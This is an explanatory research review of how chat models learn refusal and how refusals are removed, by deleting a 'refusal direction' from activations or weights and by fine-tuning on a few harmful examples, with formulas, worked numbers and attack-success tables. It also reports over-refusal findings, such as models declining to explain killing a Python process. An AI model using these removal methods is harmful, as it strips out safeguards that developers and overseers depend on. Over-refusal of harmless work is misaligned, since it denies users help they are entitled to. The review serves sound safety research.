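# What Models Still Recognize as Harmful After Their Refusals Are Removed

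## What do refusal, harm recognition and refusal removal mean?

Chat models like ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers also train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and researchers call this behavior refusal. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output) can edit them to remove most of this behavior. The edited model then carries out requests that it used to decline.

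To refuse the right requests, a model seems to need some way of telling harmful requests from harmless ones, an ability called harm recognition. Removing a model's refusals might also remove this ability, or the model might still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuse them.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text over an enormous collection of documents, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to other politicians, stray dates and what look like fragments of a web page. The chat model Tülu 3 405B completes the same words with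 two tidy sentences and stops.

This difference comes from post-training, which in Lambert's account begins with instruction fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes preference fine-tuning, in which people or other models compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. A newer stage rewards the model for correctly solving problems whose solutions can be checked.

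Models learn to refuse from the example answers and comparisons used in training. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) counts any output that partly or completely declines an instruction as a refusal, and argues that such examples in the training data strongly affect how safely the finished model behaves. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a perfect refusal of a request that the model should decline gets a rating of 7, and developers use such answers both as examples to imitate and as the preferred answers in comparisons. Developers don't need many of them. In one of that paper's training mixes, human safety data made up about 3% of the example answers and 1% of the comparison data. *RISA* (2026) includes another variant in its survey of training methods, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answers and is then trained on the revisions.

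These training recipes may produce different refusal mechanisms. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse by plain imitation, by imitation of written-out reasoning about safety, and by preference optimization. Both the training method and the model's architecture affected how the models computed refusal internally. A finding about refusal in one chat model is therefore only moderately good evidence about another.

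### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model can process a request, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For one token, a single layer does the following:

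vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each token's vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's attention part moves information into this vector from the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, a small network, works on each token's vector separately. Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

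A model's activations are the numbers it computes during such a run. They change from request to request, while the weights stay the same.

Chat software wraps each request in a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so a few tokens stand between the last word of the request and the first word of the answer. Information flows only forward through the text, so the last token of the request is the earliest place where a vector can reflect the whole request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at this token mainly separate requests by whether they are harmful, while activations at the last token of the template mainly separate them by whether the model will refuse.

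### What it means for a concept to be a direction

A vector with thousands of entries marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the classic example from word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". The words in each pair differ mainly in gender, so the direction the pairs share represents gender.

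The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. As *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it, a property corresponds, at least approximately, to one direction, and how far a vector extends along that direction (its projection) changes steadily with how strongly the property is present. Multiplying the vector and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives the projection. For example, suppose the direction for "harmful" in a two-dimensional space is (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (3, 1) scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A request with activations (1, −2) scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the first request would register as more harmful.

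Researchers usually find such a direction by subtraction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference. Researchers can then read the direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off activations. They can also delete the part of each activation that lies along the direction, which is called directional ablation, or add the direction to the activations during a run to see how the output changes, which is called steering. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, ordinarily lists the physical benefits of yoga when asked. After Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, it refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

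That reply also gives a reason to be somewhat cautious about the names of directions. The added vector may have triggered refusal, with the talk of danger following as a justification, or it may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, which then led to refusal. Arditi and colleagues leave the question open. They use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

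There are also broader reasons for caution. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations count as the same. A model also has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. The standard explanation of how it does this, summarized in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), is that the concepts' directions overlap instead of being at right angles. An edit aimed at one concept can then disturb others whose directions overlap with it.

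One finding hints that harm recognition and refusal have separate origins. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), probes can separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in the base model's training. If the same is true of harmfulness, the model would recognize harm before anyone trains it to refuse.

### Recognizing harm, refusing, and producing harmful content

A model that receives a harmful request may recognize the harm, meaning that its answers or activations distinguish the request from harmless ones. It may refuse. It may also produce harmful content, meaning text that does the harm itself or would really help someone do it. People often don't distinguish between these three when they talk about "safe" models.

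"Recognize" is used here only in the sense just defined. It doesn't imply consciousness, just as a smoke detector can tell smoke from clean air without being conscious. Zhao and colleagues write of a model's "belief" that a request is harmful, but they define belief by whether the activations lie closer to the average for harmful requests or to the average for harmless ones. The people who compile the test requests decide which of them count as harmful, so recognition amounts to agreement with their labels.

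A mild example can show how refusal, harm recognition and refusal removal differ. The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless. Python is a programming language, a process is a running program, and "killing" it means stopping it. In a nastier version, the user wants to stop a program on a colleague's computer so that the colleague loses an afternoon's work.

A model can recognize harm without refusing or helping. It may answer "yes" when asked whether the nasty version could hurt anybody, then respond to the request itself with a muddled paragraph that doesn't decline and wouldn't stop any program. Harmful help can also occur without recognition or refusal. If the user asks only for the command and doesn't mention the colleague, the model may supply it and the afternoon's work is lost, even though nothing in the request pointed to harm.

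A model shows refusal alone when it turns down the plain programming question. A safety-tuned model in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) apologized, declined, and explained that one should handle processes "in a safe and responsible manner". A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) declined because it could not assist with "illegal or harmful activities". Olmo-3-7B-Base, a base model without chat training, answered the question in all eight runs that *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports. The comparison is loose because these are different models, but it fits the idea that post-training introduces the mistake.

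What goes wrong inside the model in such a case? One reading is that the model gets the question wrong. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) takes this view and writes that the model perceives the question as unsafe. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, collected 250 safe requests that sound like unsafe ones, together with 200 unsafe counterparts ("kill a person" against "kill a Python process"). Llama 2, running with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 21.6%; GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. They blame an oversensitivity to particular words, so that "kill" sets off a refusal whatever comes after it. (These are results from 2023, and Lambert notes that refusals of this sort have since become less prominent.)

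But Röttger and colleagues also found that when safe requests explicitly named a safe setting, Llama 2 mostly picked up on the setting and refused anyway, which fits the first reading poorly. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, "whether in a video game or in real life". *Think Before Refusal* provides similar evidence. After training to reflect on a request before answering, Llama-2-7B correctly described the Python question as a matter of programming and answered it. But this version of the model was trained differently, so its answer cannot show what the refusing version had computed.

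Zhao and colleagues examined the activations of three chat models at the last token of each request. Harmless requests from XSTest that the models refused lay, on average, on the harmless side, and harmful requests that they accepted lay on the harmful side. So a model can refuse a request that it represents internally as harmless and comply with one that it represents as harmful. The evidence is about groups of requests, and the clusters are probably fuzzy, as Zhao and colleagues note, so it doesn't show what happened in any single refusal of the Python question. Still, a gap between recognizing harm and refusing seems to me a more convincing explanation of the general pattern than simple misreading.

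 As an account of the general pattern, it still looks better than simple misreading.

A model can also decline a request and then answer it anyway, which XSTest classifies as a partial refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore score every output for both refusal and harmful content. They detect refusals with a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and use a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the text contains harmful content. The phrase list alone is crude. In XSTest, phrase matching counted GPT-4's condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal. Many studies report only an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model produced harmful content. Neither refusal scores nor harmful-content scores measure whether the model recognizes harm, so recognition has to be measured separately.

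### Why refusal removal is a limiting case

A jailbreak is a prompt, or an edit to the model, that makes the model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People with black-box access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs, can change only the prompt. They may rephrase the request persuasively, set it inside an elaborate template, or append a string of characters found by automated search. When such a prompt succeeds, the new wording may have kept the model from recognizing the harm, or the model may have recognized the harm and complied anyway. The output can look identical in both cases.

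White-box access, meaning access to the weights and activations, allows a cleaner test. Someone can delete the refusal direction, or fine-tune the model on a few examples of harmful requests being answered, and then make a harmful request in plain words. If the model complies, a disguised prompt cannot be the reason. Arditi and colleagues stress that their edit doesn't require changing the prompt, though it does require the weights. Refusal removal is any change after which a model complies with requests that it used to refuse.

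Refusal removal means editing a model to bring refusal as close to zero as possible while the wording of the request stays fixed. Real edits only approximate the limiting case, in which the model never refuses, although Arditi and colleagues report that a simple change to the weights can nearly eliminate refusal.

In the limiting case, disguise cannot explain why the model complies, but a loss of recognition still could, because the edit changes the model itself and might remove recognition along with refusal. If the refusal direction represents danger, deleting it would leave a model that complies because it no longer recognizes danger, which is the same failure that a good disguise produces. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could in principle do something similar. Researchers can use the edited model as a known example of compliance with recognition intact only if recognition survives the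 edit. They could then compare its activations with those that a jailbreak prompt produces in an unedited model.

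## How does deleting one direction stop a model from refusing?

What a model can still recognize after an edit depends on what the edit erases. The simplest edit deletes the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found by subtracting one average from another. The deletion can be written as one line of mathematics, which shows what it is guaranteed to remove and what it might leave behind.

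### Choosing the direction

Arditi and colleagues subtracted the averages at every layer and at every template token between the request and the answer, which gave them many candidate vectors for each model. The length of each vector is the distance between the two averages.

The two averages can differ for reasons unrelated to refusal, because the harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and tone. The harmful requests came from several collections of test prompts about things like fraud and hacking. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions such as putting a sentence into the negative. To find a vector that matters for refusal, Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on new requests. They kept the one whose deletion reduced refusal the most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and deleting it barely changed the model's output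 on those requests.

They also ruled out candidate directions from the last layers. Many refusals begin with the word "I", and a direction there may do little more than make "I" the next word. Deleting it would keep the model from writing "I cannot" without changing whatever had led it to refuse.

All of these checks concern refusal. None of them tests whether the chosen direction tracks harm, so they can't settle what it represents.

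### The deletion, worked through

To delete the direction, one first rescales it to length 1 and calls the result r. Each activation x then becomes

x' = x − r(r·x)

The term r·x is the projection from the previous section. Multiplying r by this number gives the part of x that lies along r, and the formula subtracts that part from x.

If x = (3, 1, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection of x onto r is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. The part of x along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0). Subtracting it from x leaves x' = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The projection of x' onto r is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, so x' has no component along r. The third coordinate is still 2 because r's third coordinate is 0.

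Deleting r can leave other differences between harmful and harmless requests intact. Suppose the vector above came from a harmful request, and a harmless one has activations (1, −2, −2). Their projections onto r are 2.6 and −1. The deletion turns the harmless vector into (1.6, −1.2, −2), and both projections become 0, so a probe that reads only r can't tell the requests apart. But their third coordinates are still 2 and −2. If harmful and harmless requests in a real model also differ outside r, the edited model still has the information it would need to distinguish them. We can't tell from the formula whether they do, because it guarantees only that the component along r is removed.

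Arditi and colleagues apply the formula to every token at every layer, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the residual stream. Someone with the weights can also make the edit permanent by changing them so that no part of the model writes along r. People who publish models edited this way call the technique abliteration.

Adding the direction is simpler. The researchers add the difference between the averages, at its full length, to the activations at one layer. This moves the activations for a harmless request toward where those for harmful requests usually lie.

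### Two tests on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues ran both edits on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The developers of Qwen and Yi aligned their models by fine-tuning, while the developers of Gemma and Llama used preference optimization, so the results don't depend on one training method.

The deletion test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. None of these requests were used to find the direction. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. After the deletion, refusals fell in every model and unsafe answers became common. For example, the unedited Llama 3 8B declined to write a defamatory article about a president, but the edited version wrote one in the style of a tabloid exposé.

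The addition test used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models ordinarily carried these out, and with the direction added they refused them.

Arditi and colleagues conclude from the two results that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the direction changed the model's behavior. A probe might find a direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones even if the model doesn't use it. Even if the direction is sufficient for refusal, other things could also cause it. Arditi and colleagues also describe their work as an existence proof and say that there are probably better ways to extract the direction.

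### How often the edited models produced harmful content

Arditi and colleagues also measured attack success rates on six of the models, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own automatic judge. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Someone who has the weights can leave this prompt out, so the researchers tested the edited models with and without it.

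| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a large difference to Llama 2 and little to Qwen. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that this doesn't explain the whole gap. Arditi and colleagues think the two families may respond differently to system-level instructions in general.

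The Llama 2 results are hard to explain with the simplest version of the single-direction account. The deletion leaves nothing along r with or without a system prompt, yet with the system prompt, more than three quarters of the edited Llama-2 7B's responses weren't counted as harmful. Something other than r must have shaped those responses. The system prompt may trigger refusal by another route, or it may produce answers that neither refuse nor help, which an attack success rate can't distinguish from refusals. In the same setting, searching for a separate string of characters to append to each request succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama-2 7B, so deleting the direction isn't always the more effective attack.

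"The edited model" is therefore too imprecise a description for the comparison with jailbreak prompts. The edited Llama-2 7B comes fairly close to the limiting case only when it runs without its system prompt.

### Does the edit remove refusal and nothing else?

If the deletion damaged a model's general abilities, a later failure to recognize harm might be part of that damage. Arditi and colleagues therefore gave standard tests to the edited and unedited models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. The changes on science questions and school mathematics problems were also small, and some were gains. Across all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score on these tests that changed by more than chance would explain.

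The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The edited models consistently did worse on it. Among the largest models, scores fell by between 1.0 point (Llama-2 70B) and 3.5 points (Yi 34B).

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions are close to the kind that models refuse, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. An edit aimed at refusal could reasonably change how models answer them. They add that earlier researchers saw the same fall in scores after removing refusals by fine-tuning, which makes the deletion formula itself a less likely cause. They also screened out candidate directions that disturbed the model's output on harmless requests, but that screening can't protect behavior on questions that lie between harmless and harmful. So the fall may come from losing a general caution that models use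 both to refuse requests and to reject dubious claims. Or the models may have lost some ability to tell true from false, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Newer measurements of general ability mostly agree with the older ones. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, edited 24 open models. DeepSeek-V3's MMLU score fell the most, by 2.8 points, and no other model's score moved by more than 0.6 points. However, some of these models kept nearly all their refusals, so we should expect little change in their MMLU scores.

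Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested 42 edited versions of ten models on knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming. Each version's average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But one version of OLMo-2-32B, which was edited by optimizing the weights directly rather than by deleting a direction, lost 13.2 points on a programming test. Young also cites a study in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never led to refusals, a side effect that a test of knowledge or mathematics would miss.

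In Young's study, refusals of harmless requests also fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited versions. The exception was an edit that had failed to remove refusals of harmful requests too. This fits the earlier finding that a model can refuse requests it represents as harmless. If a mistaken refusal uses the same final step as a justified one, deleting that step should stop both.

None of these tests measures harm recognition. A model could lose its ability to judge a request harmful without any change in its MMLU score, and a drop of a few points on TruthfulQA wouldn't necessarily mean that its moral judgment had gotten worse.

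### One direction or several?

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other five cover requests beyond a model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a human, incomplete requests, unanswerable ones, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. They computed a direction for each kind by the same subtraction of averages, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

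They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and information.

When Joad and colleagues added these directions to the activations, most of them had similar effects. They used 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, while adding the direction for incomplete requests produced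 short expressions of confusion.

The similarity between the directions' effects needs some qualification. In Qwen-7B, the direction from incomplete requests didn't change the refusal rate for harmful requests, which stayed at 50%. And when refusal rates are close to 100%, they can hardly differ between directions. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, though the directions unrelated to safety took effect a little more gradually.

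The differences were larger with deletion. According to Joad and colleagues, deleting the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the edited models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. The limiting case concerns harmful requests, so a model that carries out all of them has lost the relevant refusals even if it still asks for missing information.

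On a pool of requests from all 11 kinds, deleting the safety direction turned only 12.5% of Qwen-7B's refusals into other responses, and only 1.8% of Gemma's. Deleting a single direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds turned 87.1% and 81.1%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse of safety refusals, since more than half of the kinds concern safety. They also contrast with the 79.2% attack success rate that Arditi and colleagues report for Qwen 7B. The examples used to compute each direction may explain part of this contrast. Joad and colleagues averaged over 32 requests of a single kind, and Arditi and colleagues over 128 from several collections. Deleting the mixed direction removed most refusals of every kind, so the kinds of refusal share a good deal even though they are distinct.

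Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large set. They found a core of features that were active across the kinds of refusal, and a larger number that were specific to one or two kinds. If the directions are different mixtures of the same core features, that would explain why they have such similar effects despite being far apart geometrically.

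Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) also challenge the idea of a single refusal direction. According to Young, they searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train models, instead of subtracting averages. They found what they call concept cones. In mathematics, a cone consists of all the directions one can make by adding a few basic ones in any positive amounts. If refusal occupies a cone with several dimensions, the difference between the averages is one of many directions that can control it. They also found that changing one direction can alter the effect of another at right angles to it. This can happen because later layers combine information from different directions.

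The later work is largely compatible with the findings of Arditi and colleagues. Their experiments show that changing one direction is enough to control most refusals, while the later work shows that the model's representation of refusal involves more than one direction. Young similarly argues that finding several dimensions of refusal doesn't establish that you have to delete several to remove it. He also cites work on Llama-3-8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal while smaller ones, such as one related to role-play, adjusted it.

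If deleting one direction removes most refusals of harmful requests, then the edit is narrow, and much of what the model represents about those requests could survive it. This argument about harm recognition relies little on the stronger claim that refusal is one direction, which now looks wrong.

### Refusals that survive in larger and newer models

The models of 2024 were comparatively easy to edit, and later experiments have had more mixed results. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited very large models, including mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and only a few of them process any given token. The largest, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters. They found refusal spread across many layers, especially in models of this size, so editing a few middle layers is no longer enough. The number of layers that need editing is separate from the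 number of directions that need deleting. Arditi and colleagues, for example, delete a single direction at every layer.

Size didn't predict how much refusal a model lost. Kimi K2's refusals fell by 22.8 points, while those of Mistral-Large, about an eighth of its size, didn't fall. Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the type of safety training the best predictor. But they list the same training method for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, whose refusals fell by 38.9 and 1.4 points, so the method alone can't explain the difference.

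They also tried to remove only Kimi K2's refusals about cybersecurity, by computing the direction from requests on that subject alone. On their own test set, these refusals fell from 100% to 7%, while refusals of requests for sexually explicit content stayed at 100% and refusals concerning misinformation fell only to 88%. The effect was weaker on requests from public test sets, where refusals about cybercrime fell from 88% to 51%. This is more evidence that refusal has parts. An edit can also depend heavily on the examples used to compute it. Hadetskyi and colleagues saw the edited models comply less the further a request was from those examples.

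The models that Hadetskyi and colleagues call "resistant" resisted one particular edit, which changed at most 30% of the layers. The researchers acknowledge that other tools can remove Mistral-Large's refusals across all subjects. They detected refusals by matching phrases. They also work for Cracken AI, a company that wants unrestricted models for authorized security testing, so they have a practical stake in selective removal.

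How a model is taught about harm during pretraining can also make its refusals harder to remove. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 that had been pretrained with different safety measures. One version was trained on filtered text, unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, tags marking harmful content and examples of refusal. It kept most of its refusals after the edit. A version trained without the tags and refusal examples refused many harmful requests at first but lost many of those refusals after the edit. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining measures spreads safety information more widely through the model, so deleting one direction can't remove all of it.

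The experiment used only 50 harmful requests per model, and its edit may have been weak. Agnihotri and colleagues subtracted each group's average from its activations, then took the direction along which the activations still varied most. That subtraction removes the difference between harmful and harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues use. Qwen3 lost no refusals in this experiment, but Hadetskyi and colleagues removed many from Qwen3-8B, so whether the edit works may depend on how the direction is found.

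Young tested whether newer models are harder to edit. He compared five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer one, on 972 harmful requests, and used an automatic judge called WildGuard to identify refusals. Besides deleting the difference between the averages, he tried several other edits, including the one that optimizes the weights directly. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

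| Pair | Model | Unedited | Difference in averages deleted | Lowest rate after any edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 26.6 |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 0.6 |
| OLMo | OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 |
| | Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 3.7 |
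| | Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 |
| Small Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 4.7 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 |

The plain deletion left more refusals in the newer model of every pair except Mistral Small, and it did not reduce Gemma-4-31B's refusals at all. The pattern was less consistent with the other edits. After the optimized edit, Gemma-4-31B refused only 0.6% of the requests. Averaged over the edits that delete directions, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. With the optimized edit, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more.

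Several of these differences may have little to do with resistance. The newer models in the two Qwen pairs and the Mistral pair already refused considerably more before any edit. Repeating the search for the best edit on the small pair changed refusal rates by a median of 9.4 points, and once by 25.2. Young estimated this variation in two ways, and among the larger pairs, only OLMo's increase after directions were deleted was clearly bigger than both estimates. Gemma's average increase came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code that Young compiled himself, and it reversed on the public test sets.

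Part of the apparent resistance comes from architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each layer's parts before adding it to the residual stream, which restores some of the deleted direction. When Young corrected one of the edits for this, Gemma-4-31B's refusals fell by another 19.9 points, but its average score on the ability tests dropped by 21.4, a much larger loss than Arditi and colleagues found. Such a loss is avoidable, however. Young had limited how far each edit could change a model's output on harmless requests, and versions that other people published without this limit did better on some models. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, and its average ability score stayed within 1 point of the original's.

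It still seems possible to remove refusals completely from recent models, but the plain deletion often doesn't do so. If an edited model still refuses most harmful requests, as Gemma-4-31B does after the plain deletion, then finding that it recognizes harm is almost no evidence about whether recognition can exist without refusal.

### Responses that are neither refusals nor harmful

When Young's edited models in the four larger pairs gave responses that WildGuard did not count as refusals, HarmBench's judge rated 75.1% of those responses harmful.

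Very few of these can have been gibberish, since at most 0.6% of any main edited model's responses were empty, repetitive or garbled. Some were probably cut off before the harmful part, because about two thirds of the responses that didn't refuse hit the length limit. Others may reflect a lack of skill, which deleting a direction may do little to fix. In a study Young cites, deleting a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

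Warnings also make refusals harder to measure. Young found that counting stock phrases across whole responses gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's for the edited models, mainly because long answers often contained a disclaimer after the opening. Agnihotri and colleagues had the same problem with some responses that began with a caution and then gave substantive guidance. WildGuard isn't a perfect standard either, since nobody has checked its labels against human labels on edited models.

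In an answer of this kind, the model no longer declines but still writes the warnings that used to accompany its refusals. The text alone can't show whether the model still recognizes the harm or has only learned to attach these phrases to certain topics.

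## How do a few training examples undo refusal?

The other common way to remove refusals is harmful fine-tuning, which means training the model further on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Ten of these pairs can be enough to undo much of a model's safety training, which may have used thousands or even millions of examples.

### Ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The first was Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI has not released the weights of the second, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it let customers fine-tune the model by uploading examples.

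They then tested the models on 330 different harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses rated 5.

| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

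Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just the first ten examples cost less than $0.20 and produced almost the whole effect. Llama 2 needed more examples, but its rate of complying with harmful requests stopped rising after 50. The test requests didn't overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than to repeat memorized answers.

A response with a rating below 5 isn't necessarily a refusal, so these rates may understate how often the models complied. Throughout the tests, the models were also told to carry out whatever the user asked. The original models received the same instruction and still produced almost nothing harmful, so the instruction alone can't explain the results. But the trained models may have partly relied on it, and Qi and colleagues' main test doesn't show how those models would have responded without it.

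Later researchers got similar results with other models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters refused every unsafe instruction before harmful fine-tuning and about 1% afterwards. It also cites a team that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples raised attack success rates above 70% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both newer than Llama 2. The rates were also high in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a larger model isn't automatically safer from this kind of training.

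### Why so little training is enough

A chat model can already write harmful answers, so harmful fine-tuning only has to make it do so. The base models behind Llama 2 and Gemma often write them when asked. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of harmful requests, and the base version of Gemma-7B to 85.4%.

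Qi and colleagues also propose that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. "Shallow" refers to how far the change extends into the reply, not to the model's layers, since any layer can affect the first token.

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on one token. Suppose a model that receives a harmful request begins its reply with "I" 98% of the time and with "Sure" 2% of the time. After "I" it almost always goes on to refuse, and complies only 1% of the time. After "Sure" it complies 95% of the time. The overall chance that it complies is

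0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.95 ≈ 0.03

Now suppose that training changes only the first token, so that the model begins with "I" 5% of the time and with "Sure" 95% of the time. The chance becomes

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

The model now complies 90% of the time, up from 3%, but what it writes after either opening has not changed.

Fine-tuning tends to produce this kind of change because of how it assigns blame for errors. It adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for one example answer is

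loss = −log p(first token) − log p(second token, given the first) − …

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token of the example answer. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.1. A safety-trained model gives a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, but once the opening is in place, the rest is much easier to predict. So the first few tokens have the largest errors, and training corrects those most strongly.

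Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss was highest on the first few tokens of the reply, and so was the gradient, which measures how strongly each token pushes the weights to change. The model's predictions also changed most there. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

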